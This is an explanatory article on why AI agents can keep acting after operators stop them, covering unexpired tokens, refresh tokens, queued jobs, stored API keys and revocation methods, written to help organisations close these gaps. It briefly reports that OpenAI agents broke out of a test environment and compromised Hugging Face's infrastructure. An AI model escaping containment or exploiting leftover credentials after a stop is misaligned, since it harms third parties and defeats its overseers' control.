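# Why AI agents can keep acting after they are stopped: delegated authority, stored credentials, queued work and unexpired tokens

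## What stopping an AI agent means, and where its authority can remain

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide on actions and then carries them out in other computer systems. It might read mail, query a database, place an order or pay an invoice. To do this it needs authority, which it gets from a person or organisation called its principal. That authority is harder to take back than to give. An organisation can disable the agent's account, revoke its access or shut the program down, and still find hours later that a payment has gone out in the agent's name. This usually happens because the authority had already spread to several places and the organisation removed it from only one, not because anything resisted the shutdown.

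### How an agent acts on other systems

A language model on its own produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into action by offering the model tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "create a purchase order". Many tools are thin wrappers around existing APIs (the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other), as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity.

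The agent presents a credential with each request. A credential is any secret or signed object that lets its holder act, such as a password, API key, certificate or token. The issuer is the server that creates tokens and records which ones are no longer valid. The enforcement point, such as an API server or a gateway in front of several tools, receives each request and allows or refuses it. An agent can also give part of a task, and the authority to do it, to another agent, called a sub-agent. The sequence of grants from principal to agent to sub-agent is a delegation chain.

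A single action can involve more than one credential. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, an agent first proves its identity to an MCP server. South notes that the server must then make its own authenticated request to the final service, often through custom code. Revoking the agent's credential does not by itself revoke the one the server uses.

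At the enforcement point, authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do this particular thing, for this principal, now. Most of the trouble in stopping agents comes from determining whether permission is still current. Suppose an administrator disabled an agent's account a minute ago. A token issued before then still carries a valid signature and the right name, so authentication succeeds, but the enforcement point may be making the authorisation decision from information that is an hour old.

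An agent can also hold two kinds of authority, its own rights and the rights it exercises on somebody else's behalf. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, separates the two in its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* makes a similar distinction, with one policy that blocks agents that authenticate as themselves and another that blocks agents that act through user accounts. An administrator could easily apply the first policy and forget the second.

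### Four acts that share one name

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the button is a poor model for agents, because many actors share control over an agent and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A stop button for an agent could be connected to at least four things.

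Stopping an AI agent could mean ending its process, which halts the program on a particular machine and prevents whatever that program would itself have done next. Things it has already started may continue. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions and corner cases in the software that runs agents, describes a case in which an operator kills a run after it has taken its lock but before it has installed its signal handler, and the command it launched keeps running. That command is on the same machine, and a sub-agent on another company's servers is even harder to reach.

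One way to stop an agent is to disable its account. The issuer then stops authenticating the agent and gives it no new tokens, but tokens already issued stay in circulation. Microsoft's instructions for cutting off a user in Entra ID, its identity service, list separate commands for disabling the account and revoking the refresh tokens (longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens). Even after an administrator runs both, a user of an application that relies on access tokens keeps access until the current token expires, which by default takes up to an hour. These instructions are for human users, but the separation between account and credential is, if anything, clearer for agents. According to Microsoft, an Entra agent identity has no credentials of its own, and a parent object called the blueprint obtains tokens for it.

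Disabling is also limited to one agent identity or one blueprint. Some agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's products have no agent identity to disable because they run as ordinary application accounts. Microsoft warns that after an administrator deletes a blueprint, the automatic clean-up of the agent identities under it can lag by hours or days, so the blueprint's absence doesn't show that those identities are gone.

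The button could instead revoke a credential. Revocation is the decision that a credential or grant must no longer work, together with the steps that enforce that decision, and the problems arise in those steps. Revoking a refresh token is fairly simple, because its holder has to present it to the issuer to use it. An enforcement point can check a self-contained token without asking the issuer, so marking the token as revoked in the issuer's records may not stop it from working. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US cyber defence agency CISA, states that access tokens for that service "cannot be revoked" and remain valid until they expire. That is somewhat too strong today, because Microsoft lets administrators revoke access tokens in applications that support this, but it remains true for other applications.

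Last, the button could prevent further effects. An effect is a change in the outside world or in stored data, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, dates an effect to its commit point, after which the tool can no longer undo the action on its own. Preventing an effect means refusing it at that point, whichever process, account or credential is used to request it. People nearly always want this when they press stop, and they tend to assume that one of the other three acts achieves it.

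The fourth act does not require control of the agent. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, according to Perez, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without access to the agents' processes or accounts because it controlled the systems they were affecting.

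Organisations tend to miss the converse case, in which an agent has stopped but its work can still take effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a queue had already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still pick it up and turn a reservation into a real transaction.

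*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and some enterprise platforms offered only the options of stopping every agent or withdrawing the deployment. The index did not test the controls, so it does not show which of the four acts each one performs.

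### The residual window

Zhu and Wang use the word carrier for any object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority, and list tasks, child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers and reservations among the examples. A carrier in this sense is anything in which authority can outlast the process that started it. Most carriers fall into five groups:

- Unexpired tokens keep working until the expiry time written into them, unless the enforcement point has some other way to learn that they are void.
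- Stored secrets, such as API keys and passwords in configuration files, often have no expiry time at all.
- Passed-on authority sits with sub-agents and outside services that received their own credentials from the agent.
- Queued or running work goes ahead because a system accepted it earlier, and that system may never ask again whether the request still has backing.
- Enforcement points with old information go on allowing requests on the strength of a decision they stored before the stop.

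The residual window is the time from the decision to stop an agent to the last effect its old authority can still cause. If *T(c)* is the moment of the last effect that carrier *c* can cause, then:

residual window = (the largest *T(c)* over all carriers) − (the time of the decision)

The longest-lasting carrier determines the length of the window. Shortening any other carrier therefore does not shorten the window, and if even one carrier has no end, neither does the window. An incident log tends to record when the first control took effect ("account disabled, 10:00"), which gives the smallest possible figure. A carrier that nobody has listed may lengthen the window but cannot shorten it, so an operator with an incomplete list should treat the result as a lower bound. Zhu and Wang's method accounts for this by allowing the answer "indeterminate" wherever evidence is missing, where a less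 careful system would report success after a timeout.

The window excludes effects that committed before the decision to stop the agent, and undoing those is a separate job. It also excludes work authorized independently of the stopped agent. For example, if a sub-agent serves both the purchasing and legal departments, stopping the purchasing agent is no reason to cut off the legal work, as long as that work runs on the legal department's authority alone.

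### A purchasing agent, stopped at 10:00

Consider a company with an agent that buys supplies. At 10:00 an administrator decides to stop it and disables its account, and does nothing else. At that moment:

- The agent holds a self-contained access token from 09:50, valid for 60 minutes, and a refresh token.
- A sub-agent that compares suppliers and places small orders holds its own self-contained token from 09:55, also valid for 60 minutes.
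- A job that will submit a bulk order sits in a queue for 14:00. It uses a separate service key, which only the system that runs the queue holds.

Assume that both agents' processes keep running, the job runs once and finishes immediately, and the enforcement points check tokens without contacting the issuer.

| Carrier | Effect of disabling the account | Stops working | Time after the decision |
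|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's access token | None | 10:50 | 50 minutes |
| Sub-agent's access token | None | 10:55 | 55 minutes |
| Queued job with service key | None, since the key belongs to another account | 14:00, when the job has run | 4 hours |
| Refresh token, if the issuer checks the account at each exchange | Ends it | 10:00 | 0 |
| Refresh token, if the issuer does not check | None | At its own expiry, plus up to 60 minutes | Possibly days or longer |

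The two access tokens don't affect the length of the residual window. If the issuer checks the account whenever someone presents a refresh token, the refresh token stops working at 10:00 and the queued job sets the window at four hours. If the issuer doesn't check, the agent can keep exchanging its refresh token for new 60-minute access tokens. The window then stays open until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, and for up to an hour afterward.

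Revoking the refresh token can still leave the agent with up to an hour of access, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the administrator discovers the mistake and revokes the refresh token at 16:00. The agent may have obtained a new access token at 15:59, which works until 16:59, so the window is just under seven hours. If the administrator had revoked the refresh token at 12:30, the last access token would have expired by 13:30, and the 14:00 job would again have been the last thing to happen. The time of revocation affects the length of the window only if it is later than 13:00, because the job runs at 14:00 either way.

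In the same scenario, killing the agent's process at 10:00 prevents either of its tokens from being used, unless someone else has a copy. But the sub-agent keeps working until 10:55, and the bulk order is still placed at 14:00. If the issuer checks accounts, deleting the queued job cuts the window from four hours to 55 minutes.

### What agents change

The gap in this example did not depend on a language model, because expiry times, queues and caches work the same way whoever is calling. Companies have long given programs their own logins, known as service accounts. A script with a 60-minute token and a job in a queue would have left the same gap, as would a departing employee. According to South, an agent that calls outside services is a client application, subject to the same basic principles as any other. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026),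 joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, tells organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

The carriers are harder to list in advance for an AI agent than for a conventional program. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts conventional distributed systems, where the pattern of calls is fixed in code, with agents, which assemble their own as they run. An administrator who wants to retire a nightly payroll script can read the script to see everything it touches, but a purchasing agent's instructions ("keep the office stocked, stay under budget") contain no such list. The administrator needs a record of what the agent actually did, and has to guess if nobody kept one.

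Sub-agents make it even harder to tell what work is still under way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents may create sub-agents or extend delegation chains in ways operators cannot always see. Zhou and Zhang observe that a delegated agent can also keep going after its parent has changed the plan. The parent's current state is therefore an unreliable guide to what is still running.

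Long tasks also encourage longer-lasting access. A job that takes a day will outlast a 60-minute token, and the usual remedy is to let the agent renew its access, which is why the purchasing agent had a refresh token. Renewal lets the agent finish the work but makes the work harder to call off.

The same joint guidance also warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. In fifty minutes of leftover access, a disgruntled employee working by hand might do a handful of things, while a program that makes one call every two seconds would make 1,500 calls.

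Service accounts and agents differ by degree in these respects, and a simple agent with two fixed tools is closer to the payroll script than to a complex agent. The Coalition for Secure AI accordingly recommends controls that scale with capability and risk, and allows narrowly scoped, short-lived service accounts for the simplest cases.

None of this depends on the agent wanting to continue. Khan tested six widely used agent frameworks, assuming a well-meaning operator and using ordinary Python functions in place of a model, so there was no model to disobey. None of the six fully delivered the stopping behaviour that its controls implied, and in some tests an action took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. A perfectly obedient purchasing agent would still leave the 14:00 order in the queue. The window exists without bad intent, but bad intent makes it more dangerous,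 since an attacker who takes over the agent at 10:05 has every reason to use the refresh token before anyone notices.

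## Access tokens that stay valid until they expire

The purchasing agent's access token worked for fifty minutes after the administrator disabled the agent's account, although no component malfunctioned. The order system correctly checked the token at every request, but this kind of check cannot detect that an account has been disabled.

### Inside a signed token

The usual format for a self-contained token is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes it as a set of claims, which are named pieces of information such as an expiry time, that an issuer can sign, encrypt or both. A signed JWT has three blocks of text joined by dots. The header names the signing algorithm and usually the key, the payload holds the claims, and the signature covers both. Anyone who holds an unencrypted token can decode and read it, but changing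 any claim makes the signature invalid.

The purchasing agent's token from 09:50 might contain the following:

| Field | Value in this token | What the order system compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The company's identity server | Its list of trusted issuers |
| Subject (`sub`) | The purchasing agent | Its own permission rules |
| Audience (`aud`) | The order system | Its own name |
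| Scope (`scope`) | Read orders, create orders | The operation requested |
| Issue time (`iat`) | 09:50 | Often nothing |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:50 | Its clock |
| Identifier (`jti`) | A unique string | Often nothing |
| Signature | A value computed from the header and claims | The issuer's public key |

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes all of these fields mandatory except scope, which has a separate rule, and adds the time of the last login. None of the fields records whether the account is still enabled. An issuer could add such a field, but it would show only whether the account was enabled at 09:50.

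### What the local check can and cannot detect

When the agent asks to create an order, the order system typically goes through these steps:

1. It finds the public key named in the header in its own stored copy of the issuer's published keys.
2. It verifies the signature, using an algorithm it already expects rather than whichever one the header names.
3. It confirms that it trusts the issuer and that the key belongs to that issuer.
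4. It confirms that the audience is the order system and not some other service.
5. It compares the expiry with its clock.
6. It confirms that the scope and its own rules cover creating an order, and allows the request.

In the Storm-0558 intrusion, a validation failure led Microsoft's systems to accept forged enterprise tokens signed with a consumer key, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

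Even a flawless check misses a revocation, because its result depends only on the token, the stored public key, the clock and the local rules. The issuer fixed the token's contents at 09:50, and the administrator's action at 10:00 changes only a record in the issuer's database, which the order system never reads. The check at 10:01 therefore gives the same result as it would have without the revocation. To end a token early, an organisation must change one of those inputs or add another.

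### Asking the issuer

The most direct new input is the issuer's current opinion. An issuer can give the agent an opaque token, a random string with no readable content, which the order system sends back to the issuer at each request. The issuer looks the string up and replies with a short record whose main field, `active`, is true or false. This exchange is called introspection, and RFC 7662 defines it for OAuth, the family of protocols that many online services use to give programs limited access. If the administrator revokes the token at 10:00, the next lookup returns false. (Disabling the account has the same effect only if the issuer's lookup takes the state of the account into account, which is worth testing.)

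The order system now depends on the issuer for every order. A slow issuer slows every purchase, and if the issuer is down, the order system must either refuse valid requests or let unchecked ones through. RFC 7662 allows an enforcement point to store the issuer's answers for a while to reduce the load on the issuer. If an answer is stored for 30 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to 30 seconds, as it could if tokens expired after 30 seconds and were never checked with the issuer.

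Introspection also works for JWTs, so a company can use both methods. The order system could check tokens locally when an agent browses the catalogue and query the issuer when the agent places an order.

### What OAuth revocation promises

RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, lets a program tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token, for instance after a user logs out. An issuer that follows the standard must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. When a program revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant.

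RFC 7009 notes that revoking a self-contained token immediately would require further communication between the issuer and the enforcement point. It does not define that communication and offers short-lived tokens as an alternative. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research collaborations, says that tokens a service can verify offline can "de facto not be revoked".

A success reply to a revocation request is also weak evidence that the token was revoked, because under RFC 7009 an issuer returns the same success code when it did not recognise the token. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the final denied access rather than to the first green status indicator.

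The revocation request also has to come from the program that received the token, which in this case is the agent. Administrators use the issuer's own console or programming interface instead. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft points providers to a proposed Global Revocation specification, which would let an outside security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. Even then, a self-contained token can still pass a local check after it is revoked.

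### How long one token can last

A token works until its expiry time, plus whatever clock error the enforcement point permits. The JWT standard allows a small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, because clocks on different machines drift apart. For one token, then:

time left = (expiry − time of the decision) + permitted clock error

The worst case is a token issued just before the decision, which has its whole lifetime left. With two minutes of leeway, the purchasing agent's token stops working at 10:52 instead of 10:50, and any 60-minute token can work for up to 62 minutes after the decision. If the order system's clock also runs a minute slow, the maximum is 63 minutes.

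This limit assumes that the agent cannot get another token. If it holds a refresh token that the issuer still accepts, the limit on its access becomes:

time left ≤ (delay until the issuer stops accepting the refresh token) + lifetime of an access token + permitted clock error

Five-minute access tokens do little to limit an agent's access if its refresh token keeps working for three weeks after the agent is stopped. The refresh token's expiry may not limit that access either. Many issuers replace the refresh token at each exchange, and if every replacement starts a new expiry period, an agent that keeps renewing never loses access through expiry. A thief with a stolen refresh token can do the same.

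Galluzzo and Regenscheid treat the refresh token as the practical place to intervene, since a provider can revoke it to stop new access tokens from being issued, without having to make every access token revocable. This is a sensible trade-off because the organisation avoids a query on every request, and the leftover authority lasts no longer than one access-token lifetime.

### The price of a shorter lifetime

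The bargain improves as the lifetime gets shorter, and the issuer pays for the improvement in renewals. An organisation with 50,000 live tokens, each renewed once per lifetime, generates 50,000 divided by the lifetime in seconds:

| Token lifetime | Worst case for one token, with 2 minutes of clock error | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 62 minutes | 14 |
| 15 minutes | 17 minutes | 56 |
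| 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 167 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 833 |

Shortening a token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five requires twelve times as many renewals and cuts the worst-case delay by 55 minutes. Shortening it further to one minute requires another fivefold increase but cuts only four more minutes, and the clock error doesn't change. Below about five minutes, more accurate clocks may reduce the delay with less effort than more frequent renewals.

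Introspection requires one query per request. If each of the 50,000 tokens is used for one request every two seconds, the issuer must answer 25,000 queries a second, which is 150 times the renewal load of five-minute tokens. That ratio is the number of requests an agent makes during each token's lifetime. Introspection on every call is hard to justify for a busy agent, but for an agent that makes one call an hour, it takes no more queries than renewing a 60-minute token and stops the agent far sooner.

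Short lifetimes also make agents depend more on the issuer being available. If the issuer fails for five minutes and agents renew only at expiry, about 4,200 of the 50,000 tokens run out during the failure, assuming 60-minute tokens with evenly spread expiry times. With five-minute tokens, all 50,000 run out. An organisation that shortens lifetimes so it can stop agents sooner therefore also makes it easier for an ordinary outage to stop them.

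### Refusing a token before its expiry

An organisation may prefer to give tokens longer lifetimes and have a faster way to refuse them when something goes wrong. One method uses the token's identifier field, which enforcement points often ignore. The issuer publishes a list of revoked identifiers, and every enforcement point refuses any token whose identifier is listed.

The list of revoked tokens stays small because the issuer can drop each entry once the token would have expired anyway, with an allowance for clock error. At a steady revocation rate, its size is at most about that rate times the maximum token lifetime. With 100 revocations an hour, the list holds about 100 entries if tokens last 60 minutes and about 1,200 if they last 12 hours. An incident can push the list well past this estimate, since revoking 50,000 tokens at once adds 50,000 entries.

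A token status list avoids that growth. The issuer gives each token a position in a long string of bits and writes that position into the token. The enforcement point downloads a signed, compressed copy of the string and checks the token's bit. With one bit per token, 50,000 tokens take 6,250 bytes before compression, however many the issuer revokes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the OAuth standards, has a specification for this, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid ask providers to consider it.

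Either kind of list works only if the enforcement point has a current copy. If the copy is refreshed every five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for up to five minutes. That is no better than using tokens that expire after five minutes, although it avoids the renewals. Operators also have to decide in advance what happens when a download fails. If the enforcement point keeps using the old list, it may accept revoked tokens, but if it refuses all tokens, the failed download causes an outage.

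An enforcement point can store even less if it checks the issue time, the other field that often goes unchecked. It keeps one cut-off time for an agent and refuses every token issued to that agent before then. The administrator doesn't need to know how many tokens the agent holds or what their identifiers are.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies this method to the temporary credentials a program gets when it takes on a role, which is a named set of permissions. When an administrator revokes a role's sessions, AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies every action by credentials issued before that moment. AWS checks policies at each request, so the new policy blocks credentials that could otherwise remain valid for up to 12 hours.

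The AWS method cuts off every earlier session of that role, including those of other agents that share it, and they must all obtain new credentials. It has no effect on credentials issued after the cut-off, so if the stopped agent may still take on the role, it can get new ones a second later. The administrator therefore has to withdraw that permission as well. Withdrawing it before setting the cut-off ensures that the agent cannobtain a credential that passes. Clock error needs a margin here too, because an issuer with a fast clock may stamp a token from 09:59:58 as 10:00:03.

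The bluntest method is to replace the issuer's signing key. The issuer removes the old public key from its published set, and enforcement points reject every token signed with the old key once they have dropped their stored copies of the public key. In the example, this would stop the purchasing agent along with the other 49,999 token holders. If they all request new tokens within a minute, the issuer receives 833 requests a second instead of its usual 14.

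Routine key rotation, by contrast, does not revoke any tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that systems accept both the old and new keys for a period during rotation so that existing tokens keep working. An emergency replacement has to skip this overlap. Even then, Wes warns, a custom application may go on trusting an old signing certificate from its local cache. Not every organisation can rely on a practised, automatic process for changing keys, either. Łaskawiec (2026) compared the NIST draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* and found that automatic key rotation appeared to be a request still in the project's backlog.

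Replacing the signing key makes little sense for stopping one agent, but it is necessary when someone has stolen the key. The thief can sign new tokens, each with a fresh identifier and an issue time after any cut-off, so revocation lists and cut-offs won't block these tokens.

### Binding a token to a key

An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in RFC 9449, binds the token to a private key that the agent holds. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. With each request, the agent signs a short proof that covers the request's method and address, the current time and a hash of the token. The order system checks that the proof was signed with the key that matches the fingerprint, so someone who copies only the token cannot use it.

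NIST, in a discussion of agent identity, says that DPoP can mitigate many token-theft scenarios for both human and non-human users. It does not block a stopped agent, however, because the agent rightfully holds both the token and the key and can still sign valid proofs after the stop. DPoP establishes who is using the token but does not check whether the administrator still allows that party to use it.

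Binding tokens to a key with DPoP does help indirectly. Once the agent's process is dead, nobody who copied only its tokens can use them. If the key is held in a separate signing service that the company controls, the company can also disable all the agent's bound tokens at once by switching off signing for that agent, because DPoP requires a proof signed with the key. Proofs signed shortly before may remain usable briefly.

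### What happened with web certificates

A similar choice arose on the web some years earlier. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to a public key. Browsers check the signature and expiry locally, so they too can accept a certificate after the issuing authority has revoked it.

Certificate authorities first published lists of revoked certificates, which grew large, and later ran servers that browsers could query about a single certificate. These queries were slow and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. Most browsers also accepted the certificate if no answer came, because otherwise a failure at the authority would have taken thousands of sites offline. An attacker who could intercept a connection could usually block the query as well, so the check tended to fail during an attack. Google's Chrome dropped routine online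 checks in 2012. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, shut down its query service in August 2025.

The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire sooner. The body that sets rules for browsers and certificate authorities cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and is due to cut it to 47 days by March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days, and the rules exempt certificates that short from the usual revocation duties. Browser makers still compile lists of revoked certificates and push them to users, but the industry now relies much more on expiry than it did before.

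This is decent evidence that a very large system can handle frequent automatic renewal, and that a check provides little protection if it counts as passed whenever it can't be completed. It is weaker evidence about agents with long tasks. When a website renews its certificate, the certificate authority checks that the applicant still controls the domain name, which is the fact the certificate attests. When an agent renews its token, the issuer may check only that the refresh token is valid, and it often has no record of whether anyone still wants the task done. Short token lifetimes with unconditional renewal would not help an administrator stop the agent, because it would keep getting new tokens.

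Leftover validity also has different consequences for certificates and access tokens. A thief with a website's certificate and private key must still divert visitors to a false site, whereas a thief with a working access token that isn't bound to a key can place orders directly. Six days is a short lifetime for a certificate, but in that time an agent that makes a call every two seconds could make about 259,000 calls. Expiry causes different problems too. If a certificate expires, the operator can renew it and visitors can reload the page, but an agent whose token expires between two related steps may leave a half-finished change that reloading won't complete.

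### NIST's guidance of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, NIST announced the final version of the guidance it prepared with CISA on protecting online identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that access and identity tokens should be valid for no more than an hour and that services must reject expired ones outright. The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

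One hour is also AARC's default for tokens that services check offline, and Microsoft's usual default. None of these figures is based on a measurement of how much damage can be done in an hour. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge in their draft that a single threshold is very hard to determine, because it depends on what other protections are available, and they recommend letting customers configure the lifetime. The purchasing agent's token complies with the limit, even with its 50 minutes of leftover access.

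The final CISA and NIST guidance on cloud identity tokens explains that a token cannot always be revoked across a whole system when services can validate it without consulting a central service, according to Biometric Update. The guidance describes ways for issuers and connected services to share revocation status and signals that end sessions. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version also adds references to current and emerging standards for token revocation.

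The December 2025 draft stated the difficulty more plainly but was somewhat inconsistent. It called cutting off all of a user's access tokens in such a system "extremely complicated if not technically impossible", yet it required issuers to ensure that the revocation of an identity token reaches every connected system. A provider can meet that requirement only by adding something to the local check. The draft also required providers to tell customers how far their revocation reaches and by what method. For a company about to let an agent make purchases, that disclosure may be more useful than the one-hour limit, because it shows which of the company's controls take effect before the hour is up.

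The final guidance recommends keeping signing keys in active use for at most 90 days in high-impact systems and less than a year elsewhere. These periods limit the value of a stolen key but don't affect how fast anyone can stop an agent.

Mascellino reports that the NIST and CISA guidance applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use but not to the wider risks of agent access, for which the two agencies are still developing guidelines. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that the guidance mainly covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one. The guidance therefore largely leaves out plain API keys stored in configuration files.

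### When the token and the task end at different times

A token's expiry time is a guess, made when the token is issued, about how long the agent will need access. Suppose the purchasing agent got a one-hour token at 09:50 to buy printer paper and finished at 09:53. For the next 57 minutes it can create orders that nobody has asked for, because the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry are all still valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. A local check can test only whether the token is valid, unless the token or the request identifies the task and the order system can find out whether that task is still open.

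The simplest remedy is for the agent's software to request revocation of a token when it has finished with it, which is the use RFC 7009 was designed for. The NIST draft also lists tokens that are no longer needed among those to revoke, alongside lost and compromised ones. Revoking a self-contained token has the limits already described, but the software can at least delete its copy and revoke the refresh token, so that a forgotten task doesn't leave a renewable credential behind. For high-risk applications, the draft suggests considering single-use access tokens. A token that permits one order can't be used again after the order goes through, but the order system has to record which tokens it has already accepted.

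A token can also expire before a longer job is finished. Suppose an agent reserves stock at 10:49 and tries to confirm the order at 10:53, after its token has expired. The order system refuses the token, and the stock stays reserved with no order attached. This looks much like a deliberate stop, though nobody decided to stop the agent. A longer-lived token avoids the interruption but increases the maximum time the agent can keep acting after any stop. A refresh token allows access tokens to stay short-lived without the interruption, provided the agent's software renews the access token before starting two steps that belong together.

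Renewal also lets the issuer check whether the task should continue. An eight-hour job with 60-minute tokens needs at least seven renewals. If the issuer finds that the principal has cancelled the task, it can refuse the next token, and the agent's direct access ends within about an hour of the cancellation. With five-minute tokens, it ends within a few minutes. This works only if someone records the cancellation where the issuer can see it. Many organisations keep tasks and identities in separate systems, so the issuer can keep renewing tokens for a cancelled job.

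## Long-lived secrets and stored credentials

Unlike an access token, an API key often has no expiry date. If the service key behind the purchasing company's bulk order is of this kind, it will still work a year later.

Revoking an API key is technically simpler than revoking a self-contained token. The service that issued the key usually looks it up in its records whenever a program presents it, so the key stops working once someone deletes the record. But someone has to know that the key exists and which service issued it, and be willing to break whatever else depends on it.

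Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* defines a shared secret as one held by more than one user or in more than one place, and a static secret as one that goes for long periods without being rotated (replaced with a new one). Okta, which sells identity software, found that the most common ways of giving agents access to business applications, code and databases expose highly privileged secrets.

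### How one key becomes many copies

Suppose a developer creates a key for a supplier's ordering service and pastes it into the purchasing agent's configuration file. When the agent starts, its software loads the key into an environment variable, a named value that a running program can read. The developer also saves the file to the company's code repository. After a failed call, the agent prints the key in a log, and a colleague pastes the log into a support ticket. The supplier's records still show one key, although there are now five copies of it.

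GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts such copies on real machines. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed what a piece of malware had collected from 6,943 computers, most of them build servers. It found 33,185 distinct secrets, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. All of the computers had installed an infected software package, so they are not a random sample. The count is probably too low, because the malware did not reach the folders where agents keep their memory.

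All copies of a key are the same credential, so if the supplier revokes the key, every copy stops working at once. People under pressure tend to delete the copy they can see, which leaves the others working.

| Where the copy is | What ends it | What people often do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Revoking the key at the service that issued it | Delete the project or close the hosting account |
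| Configuration file | Revoking the key at the issuing service | Delete the agent or uninstall the tool |
| Code history | Revoking the key at the issuing service | Delete the line and save a new version |
| Secret store | Revoking the key at the issuing service | Delete the entry, though programs may already have fetched it |
| Agent memory, logs and tickets | Revoking the key at the issuing service | Clear the conversation or disable the user |
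| Another company's database of refresh tokens | Revoking the grant at the service that issued the tokens | Change the password or cancel the other company's product |

Code history is the hardest of these places to remove a secret from. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, written by GitGuardian and published by Help Net Security, explains that Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, keeps a snapshot of every version. A key deleted in version 41 remains in version 40 and works until someone revokes it.

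Closing off public access also leaves exposed credentials working. GitGuardian scanned private code servers and stores of packaged software that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Some owners closed them within weeks, but in several cases the credentials inside still worked. After an intrusion in 2026, Vercel (2026), a company that hosts web applications, warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts was not enough. They had to replace their secrets first, because the secrets gave access to systems outside Vercel.

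Changing a password rarely disables an API key, because the key doesn't depend on the password once it exists. Some providers cancel some third-party grants when a user changes a password, and others leave them active, so an administrator has to check which grants still work.

Disabling a user may invalidate that person's own tokens, but an agent often works through another identity. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* describes chatbots that reach company systems with a fixed key or token belonging to a dedicated or shared identity. If a sales manager builds one and then leaves, the chatbot can keep working for everyone who has access to it. Agents that run on an employee's own computer usually use the employee's credentials. Token Security counts more than ten configuration files per agent, scattered around the machine, and uninstalling the agent may leave all of them behind.

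### What one revocation button covers

In late 2026, Buildkite, which runs companies' software build and test jobs, gave administrators a button that revokes their organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens. The button also revokes the administrator's own tokens and those used by the command-line tool and remote MCP connections, according to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*. Revocation runs in the background, so some tokens may still work after the click succeeds. Once their tokens are revoked, integrations fail until users authorise them again.

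Buildkite also lists what the button leaves working:

- personal API access tokens, which a user can paste into any script or agent
- agent tokens (a Buildkite agent is a program that runs build jobs, with or without AI)
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens
- access to other organisations
- anything a user authorises after the administrator has confirmed the action

A company may try to stop a coding agent by pressing a button that ends its remote MCP connection. If a developer also put a personal API token in the agent's configuration, the agent can keep acting with that token. The developer can also reconnect the agent a minute later, perhaps assuming the connection broke by accident.

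Buildkite's *Inspect and revoke API Access Tokens via the REST API* describes a call that immediately revokes the personal token used to make it. A separate setting prevents users from creating new tokens, but Buildkite notes that existing ones continue to work. An administrator could reasonably use that setting in an emergency and mistakenly believe it had cut off someone's access.

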